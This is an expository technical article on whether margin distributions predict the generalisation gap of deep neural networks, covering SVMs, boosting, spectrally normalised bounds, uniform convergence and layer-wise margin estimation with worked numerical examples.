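# Does the classification margin predict the generalisation gap in deep networks?

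## The generalisation gap, the decision boundary and the kinds of margin

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations (the layers) with adjustable numbers (the weights). Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right class for most or all of a set of labelled examples. Users mostly care how well the network classifies other examples. The *generalisation gap* is training accuracy minus test accuracy, where test accuracy is measured on examples of the same kind that played no part in training.

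Researchers would like to predict the gap from the trained network and its training data alone. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) gives practical reasons for this, including choosing between models and judging a model when data are too scarce to hold any back for a test. One candidate predictor is the *margin*, which is roughly how far a training example lies from the point where the predicted class changes. Intuitively, if an example is far from that point, a new example can differ from it quite a lot and still get the same, correct class.

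### Why training performance does not reveal the gap

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, are trained on the same images, and both classify 100% of them correctly. On new images, A gets 92% right and B gets 61%, so their generalisation gaps are 8 and 39 percentage points. Training accuracy cannot distinguish the two networks. Training loss, the quantity that training reduces, does not help much either. It penalises wrong or unconfident answers on the training images, so it is close to zero for any network that classifies all of them correctly and confidently, however well or badly that network does on new images.

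Real networks can also fit their training data almost equally well but differ widely in test accuracy. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) shows three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. All three have training accuracy near 100% and training loss near zero, but their test accuracies are 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%.

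A network with a small gap can still be inaccurate. If it classifies 30% of both the training and test images correctly, its gap is zero. Jiang et al. (2018) produced some of their small gaps by penalising large weights so heavily that training accuracy fell. Ranking networks by gap amounts to ranking them by test accuracy only when they all have nearly the same training accuracy.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the generalisation gap a pressing question with a simple experiment. The researchers replaced the label of every training image with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the images, and then trained standard networks on them. On CIFAR-10, an Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy with both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75%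 with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The gap therefore grew from about 14 points to about 90, although the architecture, size and training procedure stayed the same. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, while training error stayed at zero.

This is a problem for classical learning theory, which bounds the gap by the *capacity* of a model class, roughly how flexibly the functions that an architecture can express can fit arbitrary labels. Both Inception networks come from the same class, so any bound that depends only on the class is the same for both and must be loose enough to allow a 90-point gap. The same training procedure reached the network that had memorised random labels, which weakens the argument that training only ever reaches a small,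 well-behaved part of the class.

The puzzle is still open. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that newer explanations, which appeal to the simplicity of the individual trained network, lack a theorem connecting that simplicity to a small gap. It also notes, following the statistician Mikhail Belkin, that the random-label result does not by itself rule out limits on the gap that take the data into account, such as those based on margins. A margin depends on the trained network and its labelled examples, so it can differ between two networks with identical architecture.

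### Scores, boundaries and three different margins

For each input, a network produces one score per class, called a *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest score. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. A tie between lower scores doesn't count, because crossing it doesn't change the prediction. For example, if cat and dog tie at 4 while ship scores 9, the network still predicts ship.

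The *output margin* of a training example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a picture of a cat gets 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 2 for ship, its output margin is 2. If the correct label were dog, the output margin would be −2. A negative output margin means the network misclassified the example. For any network, you can compute the output margin exactly by running the example through it once.

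The output margin has no fixed scale. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) explains this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, if there are no constant offsets, doubling the weights in each of three layers multiplies every score by eight. The output margins also grow eightfold, but the predictions stay the same. Researchers who use output margins therefore usually divide them by some measure of the size of the weights.

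The *input margin* is the length of the smallest change to the input that brings the example to the decision boundary. In symbols, it is the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all changes δ for which the correct class and some other class tie for the highest score at x + δ. For an image, x is the list of pixel values and ‖δ‖ is usually the Euclidean length. If the input margin is 4, no change shorter than 4 can alter the predicted class.

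A linear example shows how the two are related. Suppose there are two classes, an input consists of two numbers (a, b), and the score of the correct class minus the score of the other is

3a + 4b − 5.

At the point (3, 4), the score difference is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, which is the output margin. The score difference changes fastest in the direction (3, 4), at a rate of √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. The shortest move that reduces it to zero therefore has length 20/5 = 4, which is the input margin. This move ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the score difference is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

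Multiplying both scores by ten changes the difference to 30a + 40b − 50 and raises the output margin to 200, but the rate of change also rises tenfold, to 50, so the distance is still 4. Another classifier, with score difference 20a − 40, has the same output margin at (3, 4) as the unscaled classifier, 20, yet its boundary is only 20/20 = 1 away. Equal output margins can go with quite different distances, which is why Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that the two notions are very different despite their similar names.

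The *hidden margin* is the same kind of distance, measured further inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, its *activations*. The layers after it act as a classifier on those activations. Elsayed and colleagues defined the margin at a layer as the smallest change to its activations that produces a tie between the correct class and another. Each training example therefore has one hidden margin per layer.

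Hidden margins are harder to interpret, since a change to the activations need not correspond to any possible image. They also reintroduce the problem of scale. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves the network's function and input margin unchanged, but makes distances in the first layer's activations ten times longer. Comparing hidden margins between networks therefore requires some correction for scale.

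In the literature, "margin" can mean any of the three, and Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) rightly complain in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that authors use the word interchangeably. It can also refer to one example or to a whole training set. Older work often uses it for the smallest distance over all training examples, which a single unusual example can determine. The *margin distribution* is the margins of all the training examples taken together.

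### Where the margin is exact: the support vector machine

The idea that distance from the boundary matters comes from an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine, which Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended to data that no boundary separates perfectly. In its basic form, it separates two classes of training examples with the flat boundary (hyperplane) that lies farthest from the nearest examples. If the score is written as w·x + b and scaled so that the nearest examples score 1 or −1, that distance is 1/‖w‖, so finding the widest margin means finding the shortest weight vector w. The nearest examples, called *support vectors*, alone determine the boundary. When this maximum-margin boundary separates the training data without error, the expected probability of a test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training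 examples. The number of dimensions does not appear in this bound, which matters because the machine can first map its inputs into a feature space with very many dimensions and draw its flat boundary there. On 7,300 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, Cortes and Vapnik went from a feature space of about a million dimensions to one of about 10^16, and the error rate changed only from 4.4% to 4.3%.

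### Why a deep network has no such formula

Dividing 20 by 5 gave the distance to the boundary because the score difference changed at the same rate everywhere, which makes the boundary a straight line. In a deep network, the rate varies from place to place and the boundary bends. There is no general formula for the distance from a point to such a boundary.

A ReLU network divides the input space into a huge number of flat-sided regions and is a linear classifier inside each one, so the simple formula for the distance to the decision boundary applies there. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the formula gives the true distance if its answer is no greater than the distance to the edge of the example's own region. If the edge is closer, a nearer piece of the boundary may lie in another region, so the search has to extend beyond the example's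 own. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no efficient algorithm finds the exact distance in every ReLU network, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. The same paper proves that, when distance means the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons.

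The distance to the decision boundary must then be found by search or approximated. Mouton used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the nearest point where two class scores agreed to within 0.001, once for each competing class. This took 8.91 million separate searches for 10,000 training images on each of 99 small networks, and such a search is not guaranteed to find the nearest tie. Jiang et al. (2018) used less computation by treating the network as linear around each example, a first-order Taylor approximation.

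### The claim, and three questions inside it

Jiang et al. (2018) claimed that an ordinary linear regression accurately predicts the generalisation gap from a few summary statistics of margin distributions, measured at several layers and corrected for scale. In the Google research blog post *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*, Jiang (2019) described the relationship between the gap and the logarithms of those statistics as "almost perfectly linear".

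It is easy to hear more in this than it contains, because people often run three questions together:

1. Do margins correlate with the gap across a collection of trained networks?
2. Do margins put new networks, ones that nobody used to fit the regression, in the right order?
3. If someone changes the margin, does the gap change?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others, as an example with four hypothetical networks shows. Suppose two of them were trained on augmented data, which included randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images as well as the originals.

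| Network | Augmented data | Average margin | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | 4.0 | 8 |
| Q | yes | 4.2 | 10 |
| R | no | 2.0 | 20 |
| S | no | 2.2 | 22 |

Across all four networks, larger margins go with smaller gaps, and a linear fit on the margin accounts for 93% of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.93). But within each pair trained with the same recipe (P and Q, R and S), the network with the larger margin has the larger gap, so using margins to choose between them would pick the wrong network both times. The table also doesn't show whether larger margins cause smaller gaps. Augmentation might shrink the gap in one way and widen the margins in another, in which case widening the margins by some other means would not shrink the gap.

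Measures can fail at ranking networks in practice. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports tests of 24 measures across many experimental settings. Each measure had at least one setting in which it got the direction of change in generalisation wrong every time, and an average over settings can hide such failures. The two main public collections of networks also call for different predictions. DEMOGEN, the 756 networks that Jiang et al. (2018) released, is for predicting the gap as a number. In PGDL, a 2020 competition with 550 networks in eight tasks, entrants only had to rank networks within each task. Testing a measure on new networks is much less demanding when they are held out from the same batch of training runs than when they have a different architecture or different training images.

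Causation is the hardest of the three to establish. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained over 10,000 networks for *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a separate study with the same first author. They systematically varied the training settings, hoping to find relationships that might be causal. But the settings change the margin only indirectly, along with everything else they affect. Farhang and colleagues point out that ordinary training methods do not control the margin relative to the size of the weights, so to test for an effect they had to build a training procedure that sets this relative margin directly.

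## Why theory links large margins to a small gap

Twenty years before Jiang et al. (2018) measured margins in deep networks, researchers proved that large margins on the training data limit the error on new data. The argument grew out of a puzzle about *boosting*, which combines many simple classifiers into one accurate one.

### Boosting and the margins of a vote

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, trains a simple base classifier, such as a decision tree, and then trains another with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong. It repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the base classifiers.

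*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) describes a case where the generalisation gap shrank as boosting made the vote more complicated, although one would expect the added complexity to widen the gap eventually. On a dataset of letters, a single decision tree misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. After five rounds of boosting, the vote made no mistakes on the training data and misclassified 8.4% of the test examples. After 1,000 rounds, the trees had more than two million nodes between them, and the test error was 3.1%. Training error had been zero since round five, so it could not explain the later improvement.

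The margins had changed, though. In a vote, an example's margin is the share of the voting weight that goes to the correct class minus the largest share that goes to any other class. The shares add up to one, so this output margin has a fixed scale, from −1 to 1. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

Schapire and colleagues backed this up with a theorem. Suppose the base classifiers come from a finite set H, there are m training examples, and θ is any positive threshold. Then, with high probability, every weighted vote satisfies

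test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + a term of order √(log m · log|H| / (m θ²)).

The bound does not depend on the number of classifiers in the vote because, when most margins are large, a vote of few classifiers can approximate the full one. For example, a vote of 1,000 trees can be replaced with an equal vote of N trees, drawn at random according to their weights. The chance that this smaller vote overstates an example's margin by more than θ/2 is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). The exponent is −N/32 when θ = 0.5 and −N/800 when θ = 0.1, so the smaller margin needs 25 times as many trees for the same reliability. If there are |H| possible trees, there are at most |H|^N such votes, which limits how easily one of them could fit the training data by luck.

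Schapire and colleagues admitted that their bounds were "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions", but offered them to explain the shape of the error curves.

### Breiman's counterexample

Leo Breiman tested the margin explanation directly in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999). If large margins produce low test error, an algorithm that enlarges them further should do better than AdaBoost. Breiman proved a sharper bound based on the smallest margin in the training set and designed an algorithm, arc-gv, to maximise that margin. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost, but its test error was higher on almost every dataset. He concluded that the margin explanation was "not complete".

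In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment with 500 rounds of boosting on five datasets. Like Breiman, they gave every tree exactly 16 leaves so that both algorithms would use equally complex base classifiers. The averages over ten trials were as follows.

| Dataset | Test error (%), AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
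|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Breiman's result held, but the tree depths in the last column may explain it. The arc-gv trees were deeper, and deeper trees are more varied because limiting the depth of a 16-leaf tree greatly reduces the number of possible shapes. So arc-gv was in effect choosing from a larger set H, which increases the second term of the bound. Its individual trees also had a larger difference between training and test error on all five datasets.

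This reply answers the objection to the theorem, but tree depth doesn't explain every result in the table. For the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms built trees of almost the same depth, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice as high.

Reyzin and Schapire then removed the difference in complexity by using decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. With stumps, arc-gv no longer had larger margins overall. Its average margin was between a quarter and half of AdaBoost's, and AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, mostly by small amounts. The decisive test of the margin theory would be a case in which arc-gv had larger margins throughout and equally complex base classifiers, but still had a higher test error. Reyzin and Schapire found no base classifiers that allowed this test, so the theory was not refuted, but it was not decisively tested either.

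Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later proved a sharper bound than Breiman's using a different margin statistic, and suggested that the smallest margin in the training set may not be crucial.

A margin of 0.9 supports a prediction of low test error only if it is large relative to the complexity of the classifier that achieved it. The output margins of neural networks also have no fixed scale, so any useful bound has to correct for the size of the weights as well.

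### A margin bound for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that makes this correction. Given n training examples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every threshold γ > 0 and every setting of the network's weights:

test error ≤ E(γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln W / (γ n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n) ).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. E(γ) is the *error at margin γ*, which is no more than the share of training examples whose output margin is γ or less. It is stricter than training error because a correctly classified example can still add to it if the correct class outscores the others by too little.

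R is the *spectral complexity*. For a ReLU network with L layers, it is

R = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × ( Σ (bᵢ / sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here sᵢ is the *spectral norm* of layer i's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. ReLU units never increase distances, so the product of the spectral norms limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the product is 5, moving the input by one unit moves the list of scores by at most 5. The output margin is a difference of two scores, so it changes by at most 10. An example with an output margin of 20 must therefore be at least 2 units from the decision boundary, so dividing an output margin by the product of the spectral norms gives some information about the input margin. The true distance may be much greater, because the scores change at the maximum rate only if every layer stretches the change in the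 input as much as it can.

The second factor is a correction for how many directions each layer uses. To get bᵢ, take the list of incoming weights for each unit in the layer, compute its length, and add up these lengths. If a layer has 100 units with identical incoming weights of length 1, then bᵢ is 100, sᵢ is 10 and the ratio is 10. If the 100 lists are instead perpendicular to each other, sᵢ is 1 and the ratio is 100. (In the general version, one first subtracts a reference matrix chosen before training. For an ordinary network the reference can be zero.)

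The data norm ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. If all n inputs have length B, then ‖X‖ equals B√n, and the middle term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as long as R and γ stay the same. Four times as much data would then halve it. W, the width of the widest layer, enters the bound only through its logarithm.

Rescaling the weights multiplies R and the output margins by the same factor, so R/γ does not change. Nagarajan notes in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) that a margin bound needs this correction for scale to be valid. Without it, scaling up the weights would shrink the bound arbitrarily without changing the network's mistakes.

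The threshold γ can be chosen freely. A small γ keeps E(γ) low but makes the complexity term large, and a large γ does the reverse. If 1% of the training examples have tiny margins, setting γ above those margins adds only one percentage point to the bound. In this respect the bound depends on the margin distribution rather than the smallest margin.

### True labels against random labels

To test their normalisation, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, both with true labels and with random ones. The raw output margins had similar distributions in both cases. Dividing each margin by R‖X‖/n shifted the distribution for the random labels clearly below the one for the true labels.

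The normalised margins were also smaller on datasets generally considered harder. They were far larger on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which divides the same kind of photographs into 100 classes, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

Bartlett and colleagues published these comparisons as curves. Farhang and colleagues reproduced the main comparison and reported figures for it, using small networks and 1,000 MNIST digits. The network trained on true labels reached 81% test accuracy, and the one trained on random labels reached 8.3%. They had trained the random-label network towards output margins of 10 and the true-label network towards margins of only 1, so the raw margins were larger for the network that generalised worse. After spectral normalisation, the true-label network had the larger margins, although they could reverse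 this order by controlling the weights during training.

Bartlett and colleagues also found that, within a single network, predictions were more sensitive to noise for images with low margins. Adding random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins changed 5.86% of the predicted labels, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins.

However, comparing a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels is an easy test. Their test accuracies differ by more than 70 points, so almost any sensible measure of difficulty should separate them. It is much harder to rank two ordinary networks with generalisation gaps of, say, 12 and 15 points.

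### Why a valid bound can rank networks wrongly

The theorem guarantees only an upper limit on the test error. Suppose two networks fit their training data perfectly and have test errors of 5% and 10%, while the theorem gives upper bounds of 60% for the first and 40% for the second. Both bounds are correct, but choosing the network with the lower bound would mean choosing the one with the higher test error. The bounds are guaranteed to rank the networks correctly only if they are close to the true errors.

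In practice, the bounds are loose. If five layers each have a spectral norm of 3, the product is 243, before including the correction factor and the constants. Many bounds for deep networks exceed 100%, so they rule nothing out. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the bounds as too loose for practical use and inaccurate at ranking models.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which a margin bound is valid but useless. Inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a flat boundary through the centre separates the two classes, and the training algorithm happens to favour exactly that boundary. The resulting classifier is perfect, so its gap is zero. But because the inputs cover the whole sphere, some training examples will lie very close to the boundary. The smallest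 margin is then close to zero, and a bound based on it allows a large gap.

A loose bound could still be useful if it moved in the same direction as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this by adding training data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, stopping each when it classified 99% of its training data correctly with an output margin of at least 10. As the number of examples m increased, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by other researchers grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, using sixteen times as much data reduces the test error to about 30% of its original value but makes the bounds more than six times as high.

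The bounds grew with the number of training examples, m, because fitting more examples took larger weights. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, faster than the √m it is divided by. Nagarajan and Kolter trained these networks on one example at a time and report that the bounds behave better with larger batches. The failure therefore depends on the training settings, but training on single examples is a legitimate method, and the networks it produced did generalise.

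### The limits of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected a deeper problem in the method of proof. Nearly all of these bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning they show that training and test error are close for every network in some class at once, for nearly all possible training sets. Researchers usually tighten such a bound by shrinking the class. Nagarajan and Kolter asked what would happen if they shrank it as far as possible, to only the networks that the training algorithm produces.

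Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and very many that contain only random noise. The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce the loss. In that step it learns the useful coordinates, but it also adds the noise of every training example to its weights.

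A positive score favours the correct class. With Nagarajan and Kolter's values, the useful coordinates add 4 to the score of any example. The noise in a training example adds about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. The noise in a new example adds almost nothing, because two random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. New examples therefore score about +4, and the classifier gets almost all of them right.

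If the sign of all the noise in the training set is reversed, the classifier gets every example wrong, because the useful coordinates still contribute +4 but the noise contributes −32. The reversed set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, so a proof by uniform convergence can't exclude it as improbable. The proof has to cover a classifier with nearly 0% test error and 100% error on a plausible training set. The resulting bound on the gap is close to 100 percentage points, although the actual gap is close to zero.

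The example also shows that margins on the training data can overstate those on new data. The output margins are about nine times as large on the training data as on new data (36 against 4), because the classifier has partly memorised the noise.

Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same thing in a real network. They trained a wide two-layer ReLU network to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations around the training data.

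Their proof applies only to bounds that control the difference between training and test error in both directions, as existing techniques do. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the method can be applied to a *surrogate*, a different classifier that behaves much like the learned one but lacks its memorised detail. The learned classifier's gap is the sum of three parts: the difference in test error between the learned classifier and the surrogate, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference in training error between the surrogate and the learned classifier. Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the surrogate's gap. Negrea and colleagues applied this approach successfully to linear regression with more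 parameters than training examples, and to an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's.

This is a good reply to the claim that uniform convergence has nothing to offer, but Negrea and colleagues themselves prove that no useful uniform bound directly covers the learned predictor in their linear regression example. Someone also has to find a suitable surrogate and show that it stays close to the original. Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted that deleting the noise weights in their linear example gives a classifier with a good bound, but they thought this would not fully explain why the original classifier, with those weights, does so well.

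### Why no measure can be accurate everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues asked more generally whether, regardless of the method of proof, any formula that depends only on the training data and the trained network could always come close to the true test error. They proved that no such formula can always do so when a network is *overparameterised*, which roughly means flexible enough to fit the training data in many different ways.

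The same training data and trained network can arise in two situations with very different test errors. Suppose the architecture can label a collection of images in every possible way, and at most half of the images are used for training. In the first situation, the training algorithm always outputs the same network, which happens to be right about every image, so its test error is zero. In the second, the labels of the unseen images are arbitrary, and the algorithm arrives at this same network by picking at random among those that fit the training data. The network will be wrong on about half of the unseen images, which make up at least half of the collection, so its test error is about 25% or more.

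The network, the training data and the margins are identical in both situations, so the formula gives the same number for both. That number must differ from either 0% or 25% by at least 12.5 points. Gastpar and colleagues show that a formula that works in the simple first kind of situation fails for roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and labelling.

Even when we know the training algorithm, if it learns certain sets of problems well, there are provably other problems on which nobody can estimate its error accurately.

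A measure could fail on most of the theorem's combinations and still work on every network that anyone trains in practice. The theorem counts every possible labelling of the images, including labels unrelated to what the images show, whereas real photographs have sensible labels and researchers train most networks in similar ways. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one can dispute which published bounds their results cover, or argue that accuracy everywhere is not an important goal. They recommend stating explicitly which data or algorithms a bound is meant for.

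The claim of Jiang et al. (2018) is compatible with all of this. They fitted a regression to networks whose gaps they already knew, so their prediction relies on information about particular datasets and training methods as well as on margins. But the theorem does rule out predicting the gap of every network on every dataset from margins alone, so tests on unfamiliar networks are especially important.

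### Margins keep growing after the network fits the data

The bounds apply to networks with large margins but do not explain why training would produce such networks. Bartlett and colleagues listed this as an open problem. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) solved it for linear classifiers.

Suppose a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two classes without error, and the classifier is trained by plain gradient descent with a small fixed step size. Suppose also that the loss shrinks exponentially as the output margin grows, as the common logistic loss does. The weights then grow forever, because larger weights always reduce the loss a little further. As they grow, the boundary turns towards the one with the largest possible margin, which is the support vector machine's solution, even though the loss has no explicit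 term for maximising the margin.

This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its output margin. Suppose two examples are at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When the weight vector has length 5, their output margins are 5 and 10, and the nearer example contributes about 150 times as much (e⁵). At length 10, it contributes about 22,000 times as much. As the weight vector grows, eventually only the nearest examples matter, and gradient descent moves the boundary away from them.

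Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin slowly. After t steps, the loss is of order 1/t, while the margin's shortfall from its maximum is of order 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the shortfall. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that increasing the step size during training speeds this up considerably for the exponential loss. They also extended the convergence result to deep linear networks.

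*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the idea to nonlinear networks. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its scores by a fixed power of c, as in a ReLU network without constant offsets. The normalised margin of such a network is its smallest output margin divided by the length of its full weight vector raised to that same power. Once the network fits its training data well enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and it approaches the exact normalised margin as the loss goes to zero.

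The guarantee is weaker than the one for linear classifiers. Training approaches points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum (the KKT conditions), but the margin at such a point may not be the largest the network could reach. The theorem also requires an exponential-type loss. When training proceeds in separate steps rather than as an idealised continuous process, the steps must be suitably small and the scores must vary smoothly with the weights, which rules out plain ReLU units.

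Comparisons of margins between networks depend on when training stopped. In the setting of Soudry and colleagues, going from a thousand steps to a million adds about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to the output margins of the nearest examples, even if the boundary hardly moves. Dividing by the size of the weights removes most of this growth and leaves the slow change in the boundary itself. That change may well improve accuracy on new data, and Soudry and colleagues use it to explain why continuing to train after the training error reaches zero can help.

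Using the same stopping rule for every network makes comparisons fairer, but the rule affects which differences remain. Nagarajan and Kolter stopped training each network when it reached an output margin of 10 on 99% of the data. Every network therefore has the same output margin at that threshold, and the normalised margins differ only because the weights differ.

Normalisation does not always remove the drift. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, kept training a ResNet-50, a standard image network, after it reached 100% training accuracy on pictures of clothing. They tracked the ratio of the path norm, another measure of weight size, to the margin. The ratio drifted downwards under gradient descent with momentum but kept rising under Adam, a popular alternative training method. Test error stayed on a comparable scale. This does not contradict Lyu and Li, whose theorem covers neither Adam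 nor the path norm. But a ranking of these networks by that ratio could have depended more on the training method and stopping time than on how well each network generalised.

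## How the margin is measured and normalised at each layer

Bartlett and colleagues corrected output margins for scale by dividing them by a product of weight norms, which assumes that every layer amplifies a change in its input as much as it can. Jiang et al. (2018) instead divide by the rate at which the class scores change around each training example. The result estimates the distance to the decision boundary at the input or at any hidden layer.

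### From the exact distance to a formula

Write f_i(x) for the score of class i on the input x. The distance from x to a tie between classes i and j is the smallest ‖δ‖ for which

f_i(x + δ) = f_j(x + δ).

To get a formula for a deep network, Elsayed and colleagues replaced each score with its first-order Taylor approximation, the linear function that has the same value and the same slope at x. The gradient ∇f_i(x) lists how fast the score of class i changes with each input coordinate, so the condition for a tie becomes

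f_i(x) + ∇f_i(x)·δ = f_j(x) + ∇f_j(x)·δ.

Now write s for the score difference f_i(x) − f_j(x) and g for the gradient difference ∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x). The condition simplifies to g·δ = −s. A change of length ‖δ‖ can make g·δ at most ‖g‖ × ‖δ‖ in size, and it reaches that maximum only if it points straight along g or straight against it. The shortest solution therefore points against g, and its length is

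distance ≈ (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖.

This formula is the general form of the earlier calculation (20/5 = 4), dividing the score difference by the fastest rate at which it changes. It is exact for a linear classifier, and Elsayed et al. show that maximising the smallest such distance in that case gives the support vector machine. Their version also works for other ways of measuring length if the denominator is changed to match. Jiang et al. use Euclidean length throughout.

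When the boundary is curved, the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the input is a single number x, the score difference is x² − 1 and the example is at x = 3. At that point the score difference is 8 and its slope is 6, so the formula gives 8/6, or about 1.33. The scores tie at x = 1, so the true distance is 2. The estimate is too small because the slope becomes gentler on the way to the boundary.

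Now suppose the score difference is 9 − x² and the example is at x = 1. The score difference there is again 8, and the nearest tie, at x = 3, is again 2 away. But the slope at the example has magnitude 2, so the formula gives 8/2 = 4. This estimate is twice the true distance because this time the slope gets steeper between the example and the tie.

### The same formula at a hidden layer

A hidden margin is the margin computed with layer l's activations, x^l, as the input to the remaining layers. The formula stays the same except that it uses gradients with respect to x^l instead of the pixels.

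Jiang et al. justify measuring margins at hidden layers by analogy with the support vector machine's feature space. The layers up to the chosen hidden layer map the image into a similar space, except that the network has learned the mapping. If margins in the feature space matter for a support vector machine, they may well matter in a hidden layer too. This is a conjecture, and Jiang et al. left open what information about generalisation hidden margins provide that input margins do not.

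A small network with two inputs, a and b, shows how the two margins differ. For positive inputs, its two hidden ReLU units have activations h₁ = 2a and h₂ = 2b. The score of the correct class minus the score of its rival is 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 5. For the input (1.5, 2), the activations are (3, 4) and the score difference is 20.

- At the hidden layer, the gradient of the score difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. The hidden margin is 20/5 = 4.
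- At the input, the gradient is (6, 8), which has length 10. The input margin is 20/10 = 2.

The numerator is 20 in both cases, because measuring the margin at a different layer does not change the network's scores. For a given example, the estimated margin at each layer is the output margin divided by the sensitivity of the score difference to changes at that layer, so only the denominator varies between layers.

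The measurement needs only one forward pass through the network to get the scores and one backward pass to get the gradients at every layer. If a gradient is close to zero, the estimated distance becomes very large, so Elsayed and colleagues add a tiny number, such as 0.000001, to the denominator.

### Which two classes, and which examples

For a CIFAR-10 image, there are nine decision boundaries between the correct class and another class. Jiang et al. measure the distance only to the boundary with the highest-scoring other class. This saves computation, but that boundary isn't always the nearest.

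Suppose a picture scores 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 2 for ship. If the difference between the cat and dog scores changes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of distance, the point where they tie is about 2/0.5 = 4 away. If the difference between the cat and ship scores changes at a rate of 3.5, they tie about 7/3.5 = 2 away. The input margin is then about 2, but the method of Jiang et al. gives 4 because it considers only the two highest-scoring classes. Leaving out the other classes can raise the estimate but never lower it.

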